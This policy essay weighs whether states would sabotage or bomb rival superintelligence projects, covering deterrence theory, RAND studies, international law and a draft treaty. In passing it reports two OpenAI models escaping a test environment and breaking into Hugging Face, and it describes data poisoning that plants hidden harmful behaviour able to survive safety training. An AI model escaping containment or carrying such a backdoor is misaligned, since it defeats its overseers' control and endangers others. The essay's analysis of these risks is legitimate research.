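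Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the national view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman (2024) used Sears's theory to reply that when people treat a danger to humanity as a matter of national security, states tend not to protect humanity and often make the danger worse. Aschenbrenner's partial answer was that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe, but that depends on China not attacking or catching up while the United States slows down.

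Some speakers combine the two referent objects. Beall (2025), testifying before a US House committee, spoke of an "existential challenge" and said the country was in two AI races with China: a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, and an unprecedented race towards superintelligence.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* finds a similar mixture in twenty-five statements by government agencies, scientific and technical organisations and the media. Some speakers cited adversaries to justify extraordinary measures, while others described risks and proposed preventing them through ordinary regulation. The sample is too small to show which approach is more common. The distinction is still useful because a speaker can warn of a danger to the whole world without asking anyone to suspend a rule.

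In November 2026, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. But it proposed mostly ordinary measures, including laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans. Governments would begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health, to build trust.

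Qing Yuan also accused "certain countries" of over-securitizing AI, citing their export controls and exclusive clubs outside the UN. The essay urged states to oppose both the overextension of national security in AI and the practice of putting one's own security above that of others. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) had used the same words in July in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the journal's website. The wording is therefore probably an official formula. Zhong Yan was writing after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and blamed the incident on weak American attention to safety. Speaking for humanity can also serve China's national interest, since Chinese companies would benefit if the United States relaxed its export controls.

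Readers disagree about how much the November essay matters. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some people may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also read the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Foreigners cannot easily tell whether the party's leaders, who are probably the most important audience, accept the warning.

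On 20 November, four days after the essay appeared, Trump said that he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs adds that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's official record of the meeting gave few further details. Sears thought macrosecuritization needed an agreement between great powers, but keeping people involved in military decisions limits only how states use AI. It would do little to reassure a government that fears its rival is about to build superintelligence.

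## The choice facing a state that fears a rival's superintelligence

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence can try to build its own first, steal the rival's work, negotiate limits that bind both countries, or prepare to live with a stronger rival. It can also try to stop the rival's project by sabotage or attack, and here the ban on force matters most. How tempting an attack looks depends on what the government thinks superintelligence would do for its owner, how sure it is that the rival is close to building it, and whether it expects an attack to work.

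### Why sole control might look decisive

The best-known account of this fear is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang. They describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems would do all the work of designing better ones. Many copies could work at once, and each improvement would speed up the next, so a country a few months ahead might gain a lead that nobody could close.

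The leading state could use its AI systems to develop weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they think any particular weapon matters less than how fast the leader could develop new ones. The worst prospect for another nuclear power is that some combination of these weapons would leave it unable to retaliate after an attack, and so with no answer to the leader's threats.

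States have usually been able to catch up with a rival's military advantage. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, because the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A state with superintelligence might be able to stop all others from catching up, so a government that waited and guessed wrong might never get another chance. The leading state's promises would not reassure that government much, since the leading state could later break them without fear of punishment.

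Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, doubts that dominance would follow so easily. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, he argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that capabilities may keep rising gradually, that China could steal American models, and that nuclear powers could protect their weapons well enough to keep deterring an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that past gradual progress is a poor guide to a recursion, during which a gap of a few months could become enormous.

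Nobody can settle this argument yet, but a frightened government may think even a modest chance of permanent subjection is worth taking great risks to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that people could lose control of AI during a recursion, which would give even the leader's allies a reason to want it stopped.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a threatened state to sabotage the leading project before it succeeds. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that supposedly deters nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney break the argument into four claims, using the United States as the leader and China as its rival:

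1. A state that builds superintelligence first can dominate all the others.
2. China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it.
3. The United States would rather slow its AI development than fight China.
4. Both countries therefore hold back, which avoids war and an all-out race.

Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether Hendrycks and Khoja are predicting that states will sabotage rival projects or recommending it. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to be doing some of both. They think states will be tempted to sabotage rival projects whatever anyone advises, and they want to make acting on that temptation less dangerous. They recommend that governments discuss which projects they would find intolerable, try mild sabotage before anything severe, and agree on ways to inspect data centres.

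### Knowing when to act

A state can prefer war to domination and still fail to notice that domination is near. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might hide a project or spread it over many sites, and that even a rival that could see the project might misjudge what the AI could do. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of a critique from RAND, an American research organisation, makes a similar objection that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

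IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is less pessimistic about spying. It predicts that China will follow American AI closely, because the American projects probably cannot keep their technical progress secret. But it notes that influential people in China are more often sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore see what American companies were doing and not be alarmed.

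A government also has to decide how much progress is too much. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because a rival could approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to fight over. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of a recursion as the red line. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections.

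They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is not very close, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company can automate its research one task at a time and may not visibly cross a line on any particular day.

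### Whether the threat would work

The RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), questions whether the threat of sabotage would stop anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state that halts its project loses about as much as one that suffers sabotage, because both lose the project. Suppose the project is worth 100 units to the leading state and sabotage would succeed seven times in ten. Halting gains the state nothing, while carrying on gains it 30 units on average, so it should carry on unless defying the threat brings other losses of more than 30 units.

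Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defiance would bring such losses, because the leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its rival's suspicions. These losses are real, but protection is also dangerous, because a rival that sees its chance of successful sabotage shrinking has a reason to act sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja recognise a similar danger, since they advise states against hardening their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

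Sabotage might also gain very little time. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile, because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware from a few vulnerable suppliers.

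The victim might then strike back. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that a cyberattack on an AGI project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes proposes that the United States at least consider bombing Chinese data centres, but calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Hu Xijin, a former editor in China's state media, threatened that China would respond by firing missiles at the American mainland, according to 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* ("Washington think tank urges White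 House to consider a military strike on China"). Hu does not speak for the government, but an American planner could not assume that he was wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence. They are right about some of them, since governments would misjudge a rival's progress even if nobody had invented MAIM. But they also expect international norms to become "more accepting" of sabotage, and an argument that helps make sabotage respectable could make it more common.

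### Comparing an attack with doing nothing

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements fit together. Let p be the chance that the rival will dominate if nobody interferes, and q the chance that it will do so even after an attack. D is the harm of domination, w is the extra chance of war that the attack creates, and W is the harm of that war. An attack then looks better than doing nothing when

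(p − q)D > wW

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would cut the chance of domination from 30 to 10 per cent but add a 10 per cent chance of war. A government would favour the attack if it thought domination more than half as bad as war. If the attack only delayed the rival and cut the chance of domination to 25 per cent, with the same risk of war, domination would have to be more than twice as bad as war. The same threshold applies if the attack cut the chance of domination to 10 per cent but added a 40 per cent chance of war. Few governments should think domination, or anything else, twice as bad as a war that could be nuclear.

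Waiting is often better than either choice, because a government that can still attack next year may learn in the meantime that it doesn't need to. But it has a reason to act now if it expects to lose the opportunity, as American advocates of preventive war did in 1950.

### RAND on preventive attack

Political scientists generally expect states to be most tempted to start a preventive war when a coming shift in power looks large, sudden and hard to reverse. Superintelligence as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe it would cause such a shift. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) nevertheless put the probability of war low in absolute terms. They listed factors that affect the pressure for preventive war and applied the list to three scenarios for AGI.

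According to the newsletter Import AI, the study found that the risk was highest if leaders believed in very powerful AI. In the newsletter's view, this gives anyone who advises governments an awkward choice. Explaining how much AI could change might make an attack more likely, but if advisers say nothing, leaders might learn about a rival's lead late and panic.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose, while a state without it would have to act on a forecast and attack a rival that might already be stronger. If they are right, the MAIM debate may be focused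 on the wrong country, since the leader could be the one that feels threatened, as the United States did while it alone had atomic bombs.

In a series of RAND exercises, participants advised the US government after somebody had apparently developed AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's traditional processes. Officials in a real crisis might behave differently, but the result fits the earlier suggestion that urgency weakens several restraints at once.

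RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose a strategy that does not depend on stopping a rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend making the United States more resilient and preparing it to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. In the calculation above, this would reduce D, the harm from a rival's success, and so weaken the case for attack.

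### How close it looks in late 2026

A recursion requires AI that can do research without people. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of them without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models. In September, the company had said in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

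Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory's progress had not sped up significantly, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

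These figures suggest that fully automated research had not begun at either company, though OpenAI was quickly getting closer. A red line would be hard to apply because a foreign government that read both companies' reports could reasonably conclude either that the danger was less than two years away or that it was not yet foreseeable.

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, and computing power is only one part of the competition. Still, China currently has more reason to fear an American breakthrough than the United States has to fear a Chinese one. Stokes considers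 the opposite case, in which an unexpected Chinese advance leaves the United States behind, and urges the American government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene.

### From espionage to bombing

The ways of interfering with a rival's project range from acts that international law barely regulates to acts of war.

**Espionage.** International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, although nearly every state makes it a crime at home. Stealing a rival's model would narrow the rival's lead without damaging anything. Stokes thinks China's alleged thefts of American technology would justify the United States in stealing Chinese AGI. This legal argument is weak because a past wrong does not give the victim a general right to do the same.

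**Cyber interference below the level of force.** A state that temporarily disrupts a rival's project may violate the rival's sovereignty or unlawfully intervene in its affairs. Governments disagree about the details. Britain, for example, said in 2018 that it was not persuaded that respect for sovereignty was a separate rule in cyberspace. The victim may take countermeasures, acts that would normally be illegal but that the law permits in response to an earlier breach. Countermeasures must not involve force.

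**Destructive cyber operations.** Most lawyers classify a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so code that wrecks machinery can count as force, as a bomb does. Koh, then at the State Department, said in 2012 that cyber activities causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably be uses of force. The usual example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. An operation that ruined months of AI training but left every machine intact would be harder to classify. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as force, but many states have not taken a position.

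Bombing a data centre on another state's territory is a use of force, whoever owns the building, and a serious strike would be an armed attack that gave the victim a right to defend itself. China and the United States can each veto Security Council authorisation, so the attacker would need a valid claim of self-defence for the strike to be lawful.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotage would be self-defence. But when they call a rival's project an "imminent threat", they mean that the rival may soon have a dangerous capability. In law, a strike on a laboratory for that reason would be preventive, like Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor.

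The law on threats is a further problem for MAIM, because deterrence requires a state to say, or at least hint, what it will do. Article 2(4) covers threats, so a state could break it just by warning that it would bomb a rival's data centres, though threatening milder cyber interference would not break it. The lawful steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are therefore the least likely to stop a determined state.

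### The strikes on Gulf data centres

In March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so the strikes do not set a precedent for attacking data centres in peacetime to prevent it.

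The strikes also raise different legal questions. Iran would have to show that it could lawfully use force in those two countries, which host American forces, and that each data centre was a military target. A government could learn from the strikes that an enemy can reach data centres and that a company's civilian business doesn't protect them in practice, but it would learn little about how the United States or China would respond to an attack in peacetime.

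### How AI projects differ from nuclear programmes

Large data centres are at least as easy to find as nuclear plants, since they are huge and give off a lot of heat. Their use is harder to discover, because the same computers can answer customers' questions one month and train a new model the next. American analysts misjudged China's nuclear programme in 1964 even though uranium plants and reactors have fairly specific purposes, so analysts assessing AI programmes could make worse mistakes.

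AI may also give states less time to correct those mistakes. Nuclear programmes have usually taken years to get from construction to a first bomb, and Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers had nearly two years to discuss China's programme before its first test. Even on Hendrycks and Khoja's longer estimate, a recursion might produce superintelligence within months.

Private companies run most frontier AI projects, unlike the early nuclear programmes, which governments ran. Company executives discuss their plans publicly, which gives rivals information that the Soviet Union and China never offered. But a rival may not know whether a government could stop one of its own companies, or whether an ambitious forecast reflects national policy or a wish to attract investors. A strike on a data centre would also disrupt the hospitals, banks and foreign businesses that used it.

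Robert Johnson expected a successful attack to set China's bomb back by years. An AI developer that lost a data centre would still have most of its research if it had copied its model elsewhere, and would mainly need new chips and somewhere to put them. Replacing the chips might be harder for China, because Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia.

The largest difference is that the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when other states bombed their nuclear sites, whereas the United States and China both have them. This should make either government much more reluctant to bomb the other's data centres than earlier governments were to bomb reactors. A government that trusts its own nuclear forces to survive also has less reason to fear a rival's superintelligence. If it came to believe that superintelligence could disarm it, it would have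 a stronger motive to attack while its nuclear forces could still deter retaliation.

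## Which restraints could still work in a race to superintelligence

Fear of nuclear retaliation is probably the strongest reason for the United States and China not to bomb each other's data centres, and it has little to do with law. The theories of compliance suggest weaker reasons, which might matter to a government that was unsure whether to attack. No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so any judgement about which restraints would hold has to be based on other cases.

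### The restraints compared

Management would work through inspectors, technical agencies and diplomats. American and Chinese officials would need a way to ask what a particular data centre was doing, and a reason to believe the answer. Building such a system could take years, though using it might take only days.

The legitimacy of the ban on force may not restrain officials who believe that a rival's success would leave their country unable to answer any later attack, because waiting for that attack would seem absurd to them. A government lawyer who has internalized the ban could object within hours, unless the leader replaced the lawyer or hid the plan. A leader who thought superintelligence would soon decide which country dominates the world would care little about reputation, but losing an ally's bases or intelligence would still hurt the country immediately.

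Moral self-image seems to have influenced American officials quickly and in secret in 1950 and 1962, but AI may weaken this restraint. In 1962 Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise attack that would have killed thousands of people. Sabotaging a computer cluster might kill nobody, so ministers would find it harder to see the sabotage as another Pearl Harbor. A leader who believed an attack would protect humanity might even see it as a duty.

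| Restraint | Through whom it works | Time it needs | Must others see the breach? | At very high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Inspectors, technical agencies, diplomats | Years to set up, days to use | Yes, and preferably the preparations too | Weak once a government has decided to attack |
| Legitimacy | Officials who accept the rule, governments that judge excuses | Decades to build, little to act | Not for an official's own belief, but yes for other governments | Weak if obeying seems to mean waiting for defeat |
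| Internalized rules | Government lawyers, officers, legislators, courts | Years to build, hours to act | Not for insiders, but yes for courts and most legislators | Uncertain, because a leader can bypass them |
| Reputation | Foreign governments | Mostly years, though lost bases hurt at once | Yes | Weak for a leader with a short horizon, unless a hostile alliance is likely |
| Moral self-image | Leaders, advisers, voters | Generations to form, almost none to act | No | Can hold, but can also support an attack |

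A crisis over superintelligence would probably be short and secret, which favours internalized rules and moral self-image. But a rival cannot see these restraints working. Chinese leaders would not know that an American lawyer had talked the president out of a strike, so they would fear one as much as before. Of the five restraints, management is the most likely to reassure the other side.

### When a legal cost can stop a strike

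A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference law could make. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units if a rival succeeded, and a strike would cut the chance of that from 30 to 20 per cent. The strike is then worth 100 units. It also carries an 8 per cent risk of a war in which the state would lose 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 80 and the net gain is 20.

Breaking the law also damages a state's reputation. On the figures from the earlier worked example, a state that looks far ahead expects to lose 38 units this way, which is more than 20, so it does not strike, while a state that looks only two years ahead expects to lose 3.7 and does. If the risk of war were 15 per cent, the expected loss from war would be 150, enough to rule out the strike even without the damage to reputation.

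If breaking the law lost it nothing, this state would attack whenever it put the risk of war below 10 per cent. A loss of 38 from breaking the law lowers that threshold to 6.2 per cent. The law therefore changes the state's decision only when its other reasons for and against attacking nearly balance, which here means an estimated risk between 6.2 and 10 per cent. For the state with the short horizon, the range is only from about 9.6 to 10 per cent.

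Higher stakes also narrow the range in which law is decisive. If the rival's success and the war would each mean a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, and the loss from breaking the law stayed at 38, that range would run only from about 9.6 to 10 per cent. This is one way to understand Acheson's claim that law does not deal with questions of survival. Breaking the law still brings a loss in such cases, but the other losses are much larger.

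No government could estimate the risk of war this precisely. One minister might put it at 5 per cent and another at 15, and neither could prove the other wrong. A legal objection could then have more influence than the narrow range suggests, because it gives undecided ministers a reason that does not depend on anyone's forecast.

### How law changes the form of an attack

Kennedy's lawyers in 1962 affected how he acted more than whether he acted. The same could happen with AI, though the result might be less welcome. Suppose the state could also choose covert sabotage, which would cut the rival's chance of success only from 30 to 27 per cent but carry just a 2 per cent risk of war. Sabotage would bring a benefit of 30 units and an expected loss of 20, for a net gain of 10. Without law, the state would prefer the open strike, which has a net gain of 20.

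A legal penalty of 38 turns the strike into a loss of 18, which deters the state from bombing. If there is only a one in five chance that anyone will trace sabotage, the expected penalty is 7.6. Sabotage then still gains the state 2.4, so the state chooses it instead. If someone were certain to trace the sabotage, the state would do neither.

That would be a benefit, since sabotage is less likely than bombing to kill people or start a war. But secrecy weakens both legitimacy and reputation as restraints. A government that denies an operation offers no legal excuse for other governments to accept or reject. Kennedy's idea of an anonymous aeroplane over China would have had the same effect.

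The law does least to restrain some of the methods a rival might find most useful. Kurosaki (2026) discusses two of them in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. A spy could copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and leave the original working normally. A saboteur could poison the training data so that the model learned hidden, harmful behaviour, which might appear only months later and might survive safety training. Researchers have shown that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets used to train major models for as little as $60.

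Whether such intrusions are illegal depends on which governments are right about sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to another's networks is a violation. Most Western governments say an intrusion is a violation only if it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with the work of government. Britain and the United States have taken positions that restrict their own intelligence agencies even less, and Kurosaki argues that this now leaves their AI projects without clear legal protection. If an intrusion is not illegal, the victim has no right to take countermeasures, though it can still impose sanctions or expel diplomats.

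Kurosaki extends the Nicaragua reasoning to covert breaches, arguing that a state that denies breaking a rule leaves the rule's authority intact. But if states obeyed the rule only in public, it would not protect data centres from covert attacks.

Poisoning also carries a risk that bombing does not: secretly corrupting a rival's AI system could make it harder to control. A government that fears its rival will lose control of the system could therefore make that outcome more likely. A government adviser could raise this objection without knowing any international law.

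Officials who know about a covert plan can still object to it. American law requires the president to approve a covert action in writing and to inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or in exceptional cases eight senior members. This lets a few people outside the administration argue against the plan in private, though they cannot denounce it in public.

### What governments could build beforehand

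In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect deterrence by sabotage to remain stable only while rivals can spy on each other's projects and disrupt them. A laboratory's security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in a foreign intelligence service. A company that improved its security for ordinary reasons could therefore alarm a rival government.

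Inspection could give each side similar information with less need for burglary. It could also change the calculation more than a legal penalty would. Suppose inspectors convinced a government that its rival's chance of success was 15 per cent rather than 30, and that a strike would reduce it to 10. The government would then gain 50 units from the strike and still lose 80, so it would hold back even if it cared nothing for law.

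Governments could start with advance notice of large training runs. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least a day before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Such notice reveals little about how a missile works but makes an unannounced launch more suspicious. AI companies could likewise report the size and date of a training run without handing over the model.

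The most detailed plan for going further comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training:

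- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, states would have to prevent any new training run.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, a run would need approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, developers would need no permission.

States would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the treaty's governing council, up to 20 times a year.

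These limits would stop frontier development, not just slow its growth. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, already took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An agreement on these limits would be exceptionally deep by the measure Downs and colleagues proposed. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it, and suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

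A numerical limit has the clarity Franck admired, but it would allow more capable models as the technology improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anybody. Similarly, better drilling technology could extend the continental shelf as it was defined in 1958. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and lets officials lower the limits. Research is much harder to inspect than chips, though, because a few people with ordinary computers might do it.

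The draft is less successful at providing a trusted interpreter. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Each would receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned and run its own checks, so either could at least learn something from the other's refusal. But a state seeking an independent ruling on whether its rival had cheated would face the same difficulty as a state that asks the Security Council to act against a permanent member.

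One remedy would be a technical body that neither country could overrule, which would report whether a training run had exceeded the limit. Governments would still decide how to respond. This would not settle what the law permits, but the accuser would no longer be the only judge of the evidence.

### A treaty that authorises strikes

Article XII of the draft treaty would let any member take "Protective Actions" to stop anyone from building superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member would need "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is doing prohibited work or "imminently intends" to. The target could be a country that never joined the treaty or one that has left it.

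The article bases this power on Article 51 of the UN Charter and calls the actions "pre-emptive", though most would be preventive. Under Article 103, UN members' Charter duties override their duties under other treaties, and a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. The treaty's members might argue that they had consented to limited strikes on their own territory, although lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent so far in advance. A country that never joined the treaty has not given even that consent. Robert Johnson noticed the same gap in 1964, when he asked whether a treaty against nuclear proliferation could justify an attack on China.

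Article XII would arguably make it clearer when states should refrain from force. At present a frightened government has to decide for itself how much AI progress is intolerable. Under the draft, a country that stayed within the limits and admitted inspectors would have good reason to think itself safe from attack. Members could use force only as a last resort, and outside emergencies they would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. They could not use the treaty to seize territory or overthrow a government, and they would have to announce what they were attacking, why, and what would make them stop.

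Scher and colleagues argue that states would probably take such actions with or without a treaty, and that writing down the conditions makes abuse harder. They would also require a state accused of cheating to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which they hope is fast enough that the accuser will wait for a ruling.

The argument against the article is that it would license attacks. The state that wanted to strike would decide whether its evidence was credible and whether there was an emergency, and a government that feared superintelligence would almost always think there was. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression. That promise would reduce the legal consequences of a strike, and perhaps the attacker's estimate of the risk of war, but a nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked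 might not keep it.

The Executive Council would review each action afterwards. If its consensus rule applied to these reviews, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft's examples are not reassuring either, because they include the June 2025 strikes on Iran, for which the claim of self-defence was weak, and Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which the Security Council had not expressly authorised.

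The draft does only partly well on Franck's test. Its limits on training are determinate, and it strengthens them by presuming that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, so neither side would have to prove what the other intended. But this could produce an idiot rule, since the same presumption would apply to a hospital consortium that trained an oversized medical model without permission. The draft is much vaguer about when a state may use force against developers, which invites the sort of argument that Franck associated with sophist rules.

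A better draft could keep the limits and inspections but allow force only after an independent technical finding, with no exception for emergencies that the attacker itself declares. Scher and colleagues might object that recursive self-improvement could move too quickly to wait for such a finding. If they are right, the treaty would have to depend on detecting preparations early, because a right to strike on weak evidence would make every member less safe.

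### The Paris Call, the UN appeal and the alert channel

By November 2026 governments had agreed on much less than this. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which leaders and company executives signed on 9 November, commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments had signed, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

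The United States did not sign the Paris Call, but American companies did, so a foreign government could ask them about their safety tests. Neither China nor any Chinese company signed, so the Call cannot reassure Washington about Chinese projects. The Call also sets no limit on training, requires no notice of large training runs and provides for no inspectors. Developers need only support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacked enforcement power.

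The signatories seem not to have agreed even on including the word "verification". The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas that need immediate results, but the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. Franck would have thought these different versions a poor sign for determinacy.

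António Guterres went further two weeks later. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged UN members to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

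An independent overseer with common methods could become the trusted interpreter that the draft treaty lacks. But Secretary-General Guterres was only appealing for one, and he cannot oblige any state to respond. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he was also due to leave office at the end of December. He pointed to an existing UN scientific panel on AI, which is meant to give all countries the same evidence. The panel could narrow disagreements about AI's general capabilities, but it would need access to companies' unreleased models to judge how close a particular project was to superintelligence.

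The United States and China have a more modest arrangement. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

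Such a channel could prevent an accidental war. If a Chinese model escaped and attacked American networks, for example, Chinese officials could alert Washington before it mistook the incident for a deliberate attack. The channel would do little to ease the fear that drives states to use preventive force, because a warning that a model has malfunctioned does not show how close a rival is to a breakthrough. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models. That exchange could be more useful in the long run, since two governments cannot agree on a threshold until they measure AI in similar ways.

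### Washington and Beijing

Under Koh's theory, the United States would have more internal restraints than China, where an objection would have to come from within the party or the army. But secrecy would keep most Americans who might object out of a decision about sabotage, and Trump has already removed some of the senior military lawyers who would have known about it.

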